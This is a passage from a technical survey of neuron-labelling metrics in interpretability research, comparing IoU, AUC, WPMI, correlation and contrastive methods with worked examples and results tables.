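The rule also does little to stop the scores from favouring scene labels, because IoU still selects the candidates and every active pixel in an image of a scene counts as overlap with that scene's label.

### What a guaranteed optimum settles

Beam search can miss the best formula because it can't return to combinations it has dropped. In one case reported by La Rosa and Gilpin, it chose "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula with the same concepts was "(white AND table) OR sink", at 0.040.

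The guaranteed search, which La Rosa and Gilpin presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), avoids this. For each partial formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that adding more concepts could achieve. It discards a partial formula if its upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far. Since the upper limit is never too low, the search can't discard the best formula, and it continues until no remaining candidate could be better.

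With the full Broden vocabulary, this takes about an hour and a half per neuron in ResNet18, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking every formula would take 400 million hours. That appears too high, because 15 billion formulas at their assumed 0.005 seconds each would take about 21,000 hours, which is still impractical.

For formulas of up to three concepts, the beam search result was classed as suboptimal for 9% of neurons in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. The conference slides report 26% for EfficientViT, a newer image network. In most of these cases, the two searches produced formulas with different concepts. Where the searches disagreed, the one guaranteed to find the best formula raised the average IoU by only 0.004 in ResNet18, 0.003 in AlexNet and 0.002 in DenseNet161.

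Some of the "suboptimal" formulas had the same IoU as the optimal ones. This was true of 27% of the disagreements in DenseNet161, so only about 28% of its neurons had a formula with a lower score. Formulas with the same score can still suggest different things to a reader. Beam search labelled one neuron "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to mean that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains none. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same mask without that untested implication.

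The guarantee applies only to one dataset, one activation threshold and formulas that grow by one concept at a time. It also applies only to IoU, so it can't correct a bias in that metric. For example, if "lamp" and "bedroom" are the only candidates, scoring both is enough to find the optimum, which is "bedroom" under IoU and "lamp" under ImRoU with r = 0.75. A better search would not help to choose between the two labels.

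The choice of metric can affect more labels than the choice of search method. The guaranteed search changed 9% of the formulas in the last convolutional layer of ResNet18. In Harth's study of the same kind of layer, replacing IoU with ImRoU cut the number of neurons with at least one scene in their formula from 460 to 181, so at least 279 of the 512 neurons (54%) got a different label. The guaranteed search is still useful for studying metrics because it rules out search error. For example, if it finds that the optimal formula for a neuron that responds to small regions is a list of scenes, the result can't be due to a search that missed a better-scoring formula.

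## Testing metrics with labels that are too narrow or too broad

A search for labels can only be as good as the metric it maximises, so the metrics need testing too. This is difficult because nobody knows the right label for most neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues start with a correct label, or the best available one, then make it too narrow or too broad and check whether the score falls. In the pet neuron example, "dog" was too narrow and "animal" was too broad.

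### How the two tests work

The missing-labels test makes a label too narrow by deleting each of the concept's marks with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test makes a label too broad by adding marks to randomly chosen items that lack the concept, until there are on average twice as many marks as before. The altered labels don't need names. A random half of all dog photographs has no name, but it is a subset of the dog photographs, just as the photographs of one breed are.

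Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 100 dog photographs in a set of 100,000. The label "dog" has a precision and recall of 1. Removing the label from half of these photographs leaves precision at 1 and lowers recall to 0.5. Adding it to 100 other photographs instead leaves recall at 1 and lowers precision to 0.5. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1. A metric succeeds on a neuron if altering the label lowers the score by more than 0.001. A metric passes if it succeeds on more than 90% of neurons in each of the two tests, for both simulated and real neurons. The rule is lenient because any drop above 0.001 counts the same, however large it is.

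The simulated neurons match their concepts perfectly, and the concepts' frequencies range from 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs. The real neurons come from eight sets, covering image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes and two sizes of GPT-2. In six of the sets, the correct label is known because each neuron or probe stands for a particular class, attribute or token. The other two sets contain neurons from hidden layers, where the "correct" label is the class or group of classes with the highest IoU. This gives IoU an advantage in those two sets, because the tests start from labels selected by their IoU.

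### Results for 18 metrics

The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which each metric's score fell, averaged over the eight sets. "Inverse" means the neuron predicts the concept instead of the label predicting the neuron. The AUC that Bykov and colleagues used to check Network Dissection's labels is therefore the inverse AUC here.

| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Errors it fails to penalise |
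|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | how closely activations and annotations rise and fall together | 99.4 | 99.9 | none |
| Cosine similarity | the same, without subtracting the averages first | 99.5 | 99.3 | none |
| AUPRC | precision averaged over levels of recall | 95.6 | 99.5 | none |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7 | 99.8 | none |
| IoU | overlap divided by union | 93.6 | 99.8 | none |
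| Recall | share of active items with the concept | 98.7 | 0.0 | too broad |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the label's accuracy on active and on inactive items | 98.7 | 53.7 | too broad |
| AUC | chance that an active item has a higher annotation than an inactive one | 95.0 | 59.2 | too broad |
| Correlation, biased sample | Pearson correlation on a sample weighted towards high activations | 87.8 | 60.3 | mainly too broad |
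| Spearman, biased sample | Spearman correlation on the same kind of sample | 80.0 | 59.8 | mainly too broad |
| Precision | share of items with the concept that are active | 45.7 | 99.8 | too narrow |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | average of the neuron's accuracy on items with and without the concept | 64.2 | 99.5 | too narrow |
| Inverse AUC | chance that an item with the concept has a higher activation than one without | 52.8 | 100.0 | too narrow |
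| Mean activation difference | average activation with the concept minus the average without | 59.8 | 99.3 | too narrow |
| Accuracy | share of all items on which the two masks agree | 23.8 | 70.4 | both |
| Spearman correlation | correlation between ranks instead of values | 64.1 | 49.2 | both |
| WPMI | a score for active items with a deduction for common concepts | 95.9 | 58.8 | unclear |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with the neuron as the predictor | 99.2 | 95.6 | unclear |

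The five metrics that pass are F1, IoU, AUPRC, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. The first four combine precision with recall. For two binary masks, cosine similarity equals √(precision × recall), and Pearson correlation nearly equals cosine similarity when both masks are small. For a rare concept that matches its neuron perfectly, either alteration lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.71, the square root of one half.

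Precision fell for 46% of neurons in the missing-labels test. Random deletions should not affect precision, because on average they remove equal shares of the marks that match the neuron and the marks that don't. But each neuron had only one random deletion, so its precision could rise or fall by chance.

The simulations mostly agree with the results for real neurons. WPMI passes both simulated tests but fails on some sets of real neurons, depending on its settings. Inverse AUPRC passes on average for real neurons but narrowly fails the simulated extra-labels test, because it can't reliably detect the doubled labels when the concept already covers half the inputs.

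The averages don't show that IoU does poorly in one setting. Among the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, deleting half the marks lowered IoU and F1 for only 56.8% of neurons, and AUPRC for 84.4%. Oikarinen and colleagues say on their project page that a passing metric succeeds at least 90% of the time "in each setting", but only Pearson correlation and cosine similarity exceed 90% in all eight sets.

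A very strict activation threshold may explain the exception. Suppose a neuron is active on just 4 of a concept's 100 images and on nothing else, so its IoU is 0.04. Deleting half of the concept's marks leaves about 2 matching images out of a union of 52, for an IoU of 0.038. The expected fall is about 0.0015, and chance can easily reverse it. When the neuron mask is much smaller than the concept mask, the union is nearly the same as the concept mask, so IoU is close to precision.

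### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Recall and precision fail at every concept frequency, because each counts only one kind of error. Most of the other failures occur only when the concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a neuron that perfectly matches a concept of frequency g, and derive how much each binary metric falls when the label is too narrow or too broad.

Doubling the marks wrongly marks a share g of all items, so accuracy falls by g. Balanced accuracy averages the label's accuracy on active items, which is still perfect, with its accuracy on inactive items. The wrong marks make up g / (1 − g) of the inactive items, so balanced accuracy falls by half that, or g / (2(1 − g)). IoU falls by 0.5 at any frequency, because it leaves out the items that neither mask covers.

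Halving the marks has the same effect on the inverse metrics. Inverse balanced accuracy falls by g / (2(2 − g)), while IoU again falls by 0.5.

| Concept frequency (g) | Accuracy, marks doubled | Balanced accuracy, marks doubled | Inverse balanced accuracy, marks halved | IoU, either test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.5 |
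| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.000025 | 0.5 |

Mean activation difference fails for a similar reason. After random deletions, the remaining marked items have the same average activation as before. The items that lost their marks join the unmarked group, but if the concept is rare, there are too few of them to raise that group's average much.

Results for real neurons fit this account. The neurons of a concept bottleneck model are trained to detect named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing. In the model tested, every attribute occurs in at least 5% of the images, and balanced accuracy, AUC and the inverse versions of both succeeded on all of the neurons in both tests. Balanced accuracy succeeded on only 9.7% of the output neurons of the smaller GPT-2, each of which stands for one token, in the extra-labels test. Features of sparse autoencoders are often active on very few inputs,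 so metrics that fail on rare concepts are a poor choice for scoring their labels.

The frequency at which a metric starts to fail depends on the 0.001 cut-off. An ImageNet class covers 0.1% of the images, so doubling its marks lowers accuracy by almost exactly 0.001. In one set of ImageNet neurons, accuracy succeeded on 16% of the neurons when the marks increased by a third, 63% when they doubled and 99.9% when they tripled. Lowering the cut-off to 0.0001 also lets accuracy pass the extra-labels test on these neurons.

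The size of the fall in these tests matters, even though a fall of just 0.0005 is enough to rank a flawed label below the correct one. A metric that barely responds to one kind of error can rank labels badly when they contain different errors. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.1% of inputs and has two candidate labels. The first covers every input that activates the neuron but applies to ten times as many inputs as it should. The second applies only to inputs that activate the neuron but misses 1% of them. Balanced accuracy falls by 0.0045 for the first and 0.005 for the second, so it ranks the first label higher, although that label's IoU is 0.10 and the second's is 0.99.

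Oikarinen and colleagues connect their results with the common view that AUPRC suits rare categories better than AUC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that view as a general rule. They prove that AUC gives all false positives the same weight, while AUPRC divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of all items that score above it. The better metric for a given task therefore depends on which mistakes matter.

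Their formula also shows why AUPRC passes the extra-labels test. After doubling, the false positive rate is g / (1 − g), and the label marks a share 2g of all items. The formula multiplies the false positive rate by the share of inactive items, 1 − g, and divides the result by 2g, which gives a loss of one half for any g. Researchers usually want this weighting for neuron labels, because a label that is wrong half the time it applies is a bad label even if it rarely applies.

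A metric that passes the tests may still need a lot of data. Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that is active on 5% of inputs and a concept that occurs in 0.1% of inputs. The neuron was active on 90% of the inputs containing the concept. Of five metrics, accuracy had the smallest sampling error, although it fails both earlier tests. Precision and inverse AUC had much larger errors than recall and IoU.

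IoU's error is small in absolute terms but large relative to the true IoU, which is only 0.018 in this simulation. With 10,000 inputs, about nine would lie in both masks. The typical error would be about a third of the true value for IoU, compared with a tenth for precision.

### Neurons whose correct label is known

The second experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues tests ranking directly. They took neurons with known labels, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and scored every neuron against every candidate label. They then ranked all the neuron-label pairs by score in a single list and again used AUPRC, this time to measure how well the list placed correct pairs above incorrect ones. A metric gets 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect pair. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 labels, only one pair in 1,000 is correct, so a random order would get about 0.001.

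This is harder than choosing the best label for each neuron separately. Suppose the correct label scores 0.3 for neuron A and the best wrong label scores 0.2, while for neuron B the two scores are 0.7 and 0.5. The correct label scores highest for each neuron, but the metric is still penalised because B's wrong label outscores A's correct one. The experiment therefore also tests whether scores are comparable across neurons.

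The first column of the next table averages ten set-ups. The other two columns are for the same ImageNet classifier with human annotations. One includes only the 1,000 classes, and the other adds 400 broader categories as both labels and neurons.

| Metric | Average of ten set-ups | ImageNet classes | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
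| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

The clearest result is that recall drops from 0.999 to 0.083. When the candidate labels are all separate classes, none is a broader version of another, and recall does as well as IoU. When the list also includes broader categories, a neuron for one breed of dog can get perfect recall for "dog" as well. A study that tests recall only on separate classes would miss this problem.

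Inverse AUPRC also collapses, although it passed both tests on real neurons. This supports Oikarinen and colleagues' warning that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

The gap between passing and failing metrics is much smaller in the averages than in the pass rates. Precision and balanced accuracy fail, yet their averages are within 0.02 of IoU's. On the two sets of bird attributes, inverse AUC scored higher than IoU, with 0.896 against 0.639 on one and 0.375 against 0.279 on the other. Those concepts are fairly common, so the weakness of inverse AUC matters less there.

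Pearson correlation performs best partly because it uses the activations themselves. IoU and F1 need a threshold, which discards information, and a threshold that suits one neuron may not suit another. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Pearson correlation in a study with human raters because it passes both tests.

Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to every activation, a flaw that neither test reveals. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in the concept bottleneck model, cosine similarity's score in the known-label experiment fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' scores did not change. Such a shift has no functional meaning, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting its own constants.

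Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on the 1% of images that contain a dog and 0 elsewhere. The label "dog" then has a cosine similarity of 1 with the activations. Adding 1 to every activation lowers that similarity to 0.20, while a label that is true of every image now gets 0.995, because the activations have become nearly constant. Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting the averages first.

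Nearly all the neurons in this experiment come from final layers or were trained to detect a named concept. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden neurons may differ systematically, so the ranking of metrics may not hold for them.

### Why IoU can pass and still choose whole scenes

In Harth's study of ResNet-18, over half of the concepts in the formulas chosen by IoU were whole scenes. This is consistent with IoU's success in the tests, which compare a label with altered copies of itself, not with a different label of another size.

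The extra-labels test is especially easy for IoU to pass. Adding marks to a label raises IoU only if the neuron is active on more than IoU / (1 + IoU) of the added items. If the neuron mask covers 0.5% of the dataset, the neuron is active on at most about 0.5% of randomly added items. IoU therefore falls for any label that scores above roughly 0.005, which is also the highest score a 0.5% mask would be expected to get by chance.

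The earlier example of "lamp" and "bedroom" shows how two competing labels can both score well. The table gives each label's test results, calculated from expected counts.

| Label and metric | Original marks | Half the marks | Twice the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp, IoU | 0.061 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| bedroom, IoU | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| lamp, Pearson correlation | 0.124 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| bedroom, Pearson correlation | 0.237 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

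Whichever label is the starting point, both metrics score its two altered versions lower than the original. A researcher would therefore conclude that IoU works whether they believed the neuron responded to lamps or to bedrooms. Yet IoU gives "bedroom" the higher score when the two labels are compared directly. Pearson correlation, the best metric in the known-label experiment, scores "bedroom" higher by an even larger ratio, so switching from IoU to correlation would not remove the bias towards large concepts.

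Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether adding or deleting marks at random is a fair substitute for using real broader or narrower categories. For 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, they replaced each class with its smallest superclass in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. IoU fell for 99.8% of the neurons, compared with 100% for random additions. For 400 neurons that stood for broader categories, they replaced each label with its largest subclass. IoU fell for 91.6%, compared with 96.8% for random deletions. The gap was much larger for some other metrics. Balanced accuracy, for example, fell for 64.5% of neurons in the superclass test, compared with 0% for random additions. However, no metric crossed the 90% threshold.

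This makes the tests more realistic, but the comparison still starts from a correct label, which usually has a high score. A broader label would outscore it only if the neuron were active on nearly half of the added items, and a neuron trained to recognise one breed of dog is unlikely to be active on that many other dogs. When the original label has a low score, the neuron needs to be active on only a few per cent of the added items, which could easily happen if the broader label names a scene that often contains the right object.

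Labels for hidden neurons usually have low scores. Mu and Andreas, for example, found an average IoU of 0.059 for single concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) used human raters to measure the Pearson correlation between hidden neurons and single-concept labels from five labelling methods, for 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet models. The averages ranged from about 0.06 to 0.25, depending on the method, the model and how the study combined the ratings. Most of these labels describe only a small part of what their neurons do, so the choice is often between a narrower and a broader label that are both imperfect. Neither test covers this case.

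## Scores that correct for how common a concept is

When two labels both fit a neuron poorly, the larger concept often gets the higher IoU because of its size. Harth's ImRoU subtracts the overlap expected within each image, but it still favours concepts that occur in many images. Other scores rank images by activation, subtract the logarithm of a concept's frequency, or measure correlation. Ranking and the frequency penalty can favour labels that are too narrow, while correlation still somewhat favours common concepts.

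### Ranking images by activation

Bykov and colleagues proposed INVERT, a method that needs a list of the concepts in each image but not their outlines. For a convolutional neuron, it averages the activation map into one number per image. It then chooses the label with the highest AUC (the "inverse AUC" of the metric tests). AUC is the share of image pairs, one with the concept and one without, in which the image with the concept has the higher activation.

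If the neuron and the concept are unrelated, either image in a pair is equally likely to have the higher activation, so the expected AUC is 0.5 whether the concept occurs in one image in ten or one in ten thousand. When some pairs tie, this holds only if each tie gets half credit. Oikarinen and colleagues give half credit, but Bykov and colleagues give none. A sparse autoencoder feature that is inactive on 99% of inputs would tie on about 98% of pairs, so without half credit its chance level would be about 0.01.

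*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies the same ranking to protein language models, using tokens instead of images. It labels each neuron with the concept that has the highest AUC. When a neuron's activations on a concept are mostly negative, it uses 1 − AUC, so a concept that reliably lowers the activation can also become the label.

INVERT and Network Dissection have been compared on neurons whose correct label is known. INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. This test put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it had to use rectangles drawn around the objects as concept masks. On two segmentation models, Network Dissection was right about 95% of the time. INVERT equalled it on one and reached 98.8% on the other.

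AUC can also be tested for significance, because it is a rescaled Mann–Whitney statistic. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005. The p-values for INVERT's labels are too low, because the test assumes that a label was fixed in advance, whereas INVERT picks the best from a long list. ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the 473 broader categories that Bykov and colleagues added make 1,473 candidates. If a neuron were unrelated to all of them and the tests were independent, about 74 would still pass at the 5% level, and the smallest p-value would usually be below 0.001. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates would correct for this, but a label would then need a p-value below about 0.00003.

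### Why AUC favours narrow labels

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, including 1,000 of animals, of which 100 show dogs. A neuron is active on 95 of the dog images and no others, and the remaining images are in random order. The 95 include all ten images of poodles in the dataset, which activate the neuron no more strongly than images of other breeds do.

| Label | Images with the concept | Active images with the concept | AUC | IoU |
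|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100 | 95 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| poodle | 10 | 10 | 0.996 | 0.11 |
| animal | 1,000 | 95 | 0.548 | 0.10 |

"Poodle" has the highest AUC, although it leaves out 85 of the 95 images that activate the neuron. Those 85 images lower its AUC only slightly, because they make up less than 1% of the images without poodles. The five inactive dogs lower the AUC of "dog" more, because they are 5% of the dogs. "Animal" has nearly the same IoU as "poodle" but an AUC close to chance. AUC therefore penalises a label for being too broad but hardly at all for being too narrow, which is why it failed the missing-labels test.

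Bykov and colleagues found the same tendency in four ImageNet models. With no restriction on concept frequency, the labels with the highest AUC were typically single classes, each covering 0.1% of the images. INVERT therefore lets the researcher set a minimum and a maximum frequency. The maximum can't exceed 50%, which rules out labels such as "NOT dog" that cover nearly the whole dataset. Raising the minimum produces broader labels with lower scores, as in these three labels for one ResNet18 neuron.

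| Label | Concept frequency | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

The minimum only helps if the researcher already has some idea of how common the right concept is. In the dog example, a minimum of 0.5% would exclude "poodle" and leave "dog" with the highest score, but a minimum of 2% would exclude "dog" as well.

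The score differs most from IoU when the search can combine concepts. Bykov and colleagues compared the two scores on the last main block of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, using ADE20K images.

| Concepts in the label | Score maximised | Average IoU | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IoU | 0.058 | 0.84 |
| 1 | AUC | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| 2 | IoU | 0.076 | 0.83 |
| 2 | AUC | 0.002 | 0.997 |

The IoU of 0.002 is below the chance level for a large concept, even though an AUC of 0.997 would normally suggest an almost perfect label. This is probably because two concepts joined by AND may occur together in only one or two images. If those images happen to activate the neuron strongly, the AUC is close to 1.

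Bykov and colleagues argue that labels chosen by AUC are better than those chosen by IoU. For one neuron, the concepts with the highest IoU included "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", while those with the highest AUC included "throne room", "apse" and "fur". They judged that the AUC concepts looked more like the four images that activated the neuron most. This is weak evidence, because a label that fitted only those four images would pass the same test.

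### Subtracting the logarithm of the frequency

Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) compares how likely a concept is when the neuron is active with how likely it is in general:

WPMI = log p(concept | active) − λ log p(concept).

If people have marked the concept's pixels, p(concept | active) is recall and p(concept) is the concept's size. With λ = 0, the score ranks labels by recall. With λ = 1, it is ordinary pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of lift. The table applies the score to the earlier "lamp" and "bedroom" example, using natural logarithms. "Lamp" has a recall of 0.08 and covers 0.2% of the pixels, and "bedroom" has a recall of 0.60 and covers 3%.

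| λ | lamp | bedroom | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.53 | −0.51 | bedroom |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.24 | bedroom |
| 1 | 3.69 | 3.00 | lamp |

The highest-scoring concept changes at λ = 0.74. A higher λ also makes the score more prone to the weakness of lift, which can be very high for a tiny concept that overlaps the neuron mask by accident.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) used this score in MILAN, a method that writes a phrase for each neuron instead of choosing one from a fixed list. MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate the neuron most, with the active regions marked. One model, trained on descriptions that people wrote for such sets of images, estimates how likely a person is to describe these images with a given phrase. A second model, trained only on the text of those descriptions, estimates how common the phrase is across neurons. The score therefore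 penalises phrases that people use often, even though the things they describe may not be common in the images.

With λ = 1, MILAN tended to produce awkward phrases, because the penalty discouraged ordinary words such as "the". Setting λ to 0.2 reduced this problem. In all four networks tested, MILAN's phrases were closer to human descriptions than phrases chosen without the penalty. The gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts.

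In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) used WPMI without training a new model. They estimated the probability of each candidate label for each image with CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. For each neuron, they multiplied a label's probabilities over the 28 images that activated it most. They then averaged this product over all the neurons in the layer to estimate p(concept). A label therefore gets a large penalty if it suits the top images of many neurons, even if the concept is rare in the dataset.

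Because the probabilities are multiplied, one image without the concept can ruin a label's score. SoftWPMI, the version Oikarinen and Weng prefer, uses the top 100 images and treats each as only probably relevant, with a probability that falls from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the last. This limits how much a single image can lower the logarithm of the product, to 6.2 for the first image and 3.5 for the last.

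One test applied the scores to the output neurons of a ResNet-50, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidate labels. Using ImageNet's validation images, SoftWPMI found the right class for 95.0% of neurons, WPMI for 87.0% and cosine similarity for 15.9%. The test can't show whether SoftWPMI corrects for frequency, because every class occurs equally often in those images. *CoSy* (2024) raises the separate concern that CLIP's own workings are hard to interpret.

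None of these studies derives λ from a principle. Oikarinen and Weng used 0.6 for WPMI and 1 for SoftWPMI. They chose the WPMI settings that gave the best results on the output layer of ResNet-50, which they also used to compare the scores. In their 2025 comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this overlap by choosing settings on 5% of the neurons with known labels and testing them on the other 95%. WPMI averaged 0.800 and inverse AUC 0.757, both below the 0.877 for Pearson correlation. Hidden neurons have no known labels for tuning λ, and in the lamp example, changing λ from 0.6 to 1 changes the label.

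### Correlation and weighted sums of concepts

Pearson correlation needs no activation threshold, and because it subtracts the averages, an unrelated concept has an expected correlation of zero at any frequency. For a concept that is either present or absent, the correlation is

r = √(b(1 − b)) × (average activation with the concept − average without) / σ,

where b is the concept's frequency and σ is the standard deviation of the activations.

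The square root is small for rare concepts. In the lamp example, the difference in average activation is twice as large for "lamp" as for "bedroom", but the square root is nearly four times as large for "bedroom", so "bedroom" has the higher correlation. Correlation removes the score that a common concept would get by chance, but it is still higher when the concept accounts for more of the neuron's activity. This is reasonable if the label is supposed to predict that activity.

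Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that a label should cover the full range of activations. They removed each neuron of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for only 1.5% of the total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Strong activations had more effect per image, but most of the total effect came from images outside the top 10%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based on its top images would leave out the animals.

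Their method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2 × "ski" + 1 × "dog". It predicts the neuron's activation for an image by multiplying each weight by the probability that the image contains that concept and adding the results. The probabilities can come from existing annotations or from estimates by SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP.

To find the weights, the method first fits a regression that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds a shorter sum one concept at a time. At each step, it tests the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops when the sum has ten concepts or no addition raises the correlation on a validation set by more than 0.02. The final score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on a separate test set. For every method in the table, a second SigLIP model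 estimated which concepts were in the test images.

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, annotations | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (scenes) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The comparison favours the weighted sums, because the method chose them for their correlation and let each one combine several concepts. In ResNet-50, the SigLIP version averaged 4.7 concepts per sum. The number of concepts doesn't explain the whole advantage, because in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the sums averaged fewer than two concepts and still had about twice the correlation of CLIP-Dissect's labels. Using related models to choose and test the concepts also raised the sums' scores. With a CLIP model used for testing, the ResNet-50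 score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, compared with 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect.

These correlations are too low for the predicted activations to replace the real ones. When Oikarinen and Weng made that substitution in ResNet-50, the SigLIP version scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.022, on a scale where always predicting the average activation scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1.

The stopping rule also works against rare concepts. Suppose a weighted sum already has a correlation of 0.35, and a class that makes up 0.1% of the images raises the activation by three standard deviations. On its own, that class would have a correlation of only about 0.09, but an AUC of about 0.98 if the activations followed normal distributions of equal width. If the class is unrelated to the concepts already in the sum, adding it raises the sum's correlation to only 0.363, so the method leaves it out. A researcher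 who relies on correlation could easily miss rare but strong responses like this one.

### Comparing similar images

None of these corrections separates concepts that occur together. If most of a neuron's top images show a spider on a web, we can't tell from the frequencies of "spider" and "web" whether the spider or the web activates the neuron. A better test is to check whether the neuron is active on images of spiders without webs, just as a possible lamp neuron can be tested on images of lamps outside bedrooms.

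*Contrastive Semantic Projection*, published in April 2026, automates this kind of comparison. For each of the 30 images that activate a neuron most, the method finds the most similar image, according to CLIP, on which the neuron's activation is below its average. CLIP represents every image and every label as a list of numbers, or vector. If u is the vector of the strongly activating image and v that of its weakly activating match, both with length 1, the method calculates

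u − γ (u · v) v.

This removes some or all of what the two images share, depending on γ, which runs from 0 to 1. The method adds up the results for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the label whose vector best matches the total.

For example, suppose that "spider" and "web" were perpendicular directions in CLIP, that u is 0.8 × spider + 0.6 × web, and that v is purely spider. With γ = 0, "spider" scores 0.8 and "web" scores 0.6. With γ = 0.5, the score for "spider" falls to 0.4, so "web" scores higher. With γ = 1, the score for "spider" falls to zero. The method similarly chose "spider web" for a real sparse autoencoder feature that other methods had labelled "spider" or "garden spider", and images generated from its label activated the feature much more strongly.

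The main experiment covered 200 neurons or features from each of four models. The table shows averages over the four models, with ImageNet-21k class names as the candidate labels. Contrastive Semantic Projection extends SemanticLens, which uses only the strongly activating images. Activation is the neuron's average activation on images generated from the label, as a share of its maximum on real images. AUC compares the generated images with random photographs, and correlation uses real images.

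| Method | Activation | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection (γ = 1) | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |

The contrastive labels did best on activation, but neither activation nor AUC penalises a label much for being too narrow. Correlation does, and Linear Explanations had a clear lead on it. The results therefore support using the contrastive method to find something that strongly activates a neuron more than using it to describe everything that does.

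Contrastive images can also help suggest candidate labels. In a separate test, a model that processes images and text proposed three labels for each of 200 features. It produced 390 different labels out of 600 when it saw only the strongly activating images, and 529 when it also saw the contrastive images. In the main experiment, adding candidate labels from the strongly activating images raised the contrastive method's average activation from 40.9% to 43.9%. Adding labels from both sets of images instead raised it to 45.0%, so most of the gain came from having more candidates.

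The subtraction can remove too much. For a feature that responded to elephants, the weakly activating images showed other animals in similar surroundings. Subtracting what these images shared with the elephant images also removed much of the information about the animal, and the resulting label was "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

The same problem affected 64 features of a model for skin lesions, where the two sets of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. With only the eight diagnostic classes as candidate labels, the correlation fell from 0.182 at γ = 0.1 to 0.122 at γ = 1. When labels generated from both sets were added, γ = 0.5 gave the best result, 0.253, compared with 0.229 for CLIP-Dissect. That difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of each score, about 0.022. On ordinary photographs, values of γ close to 1 had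 worked best. As with λ, there is no established rule for choosing γ, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* suggests tuning it on held-out data.

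## How the probing dataset decides the label

Suppose a neuron is active on every image of a dog or cat and on nothing else. The right label is "pet", but the list of candidates contains only "dog" and "cat". The table gives the IoU of each label on three datasets that differ only in their numbers of dogs and cats.

| Dataset | IoU of "dog" | IoU of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs, 20 cats | 0.83 | 0.17 |
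| 60 dogs, 60 cats | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 dogs, 100 cats | 0.17 | 0.83 |

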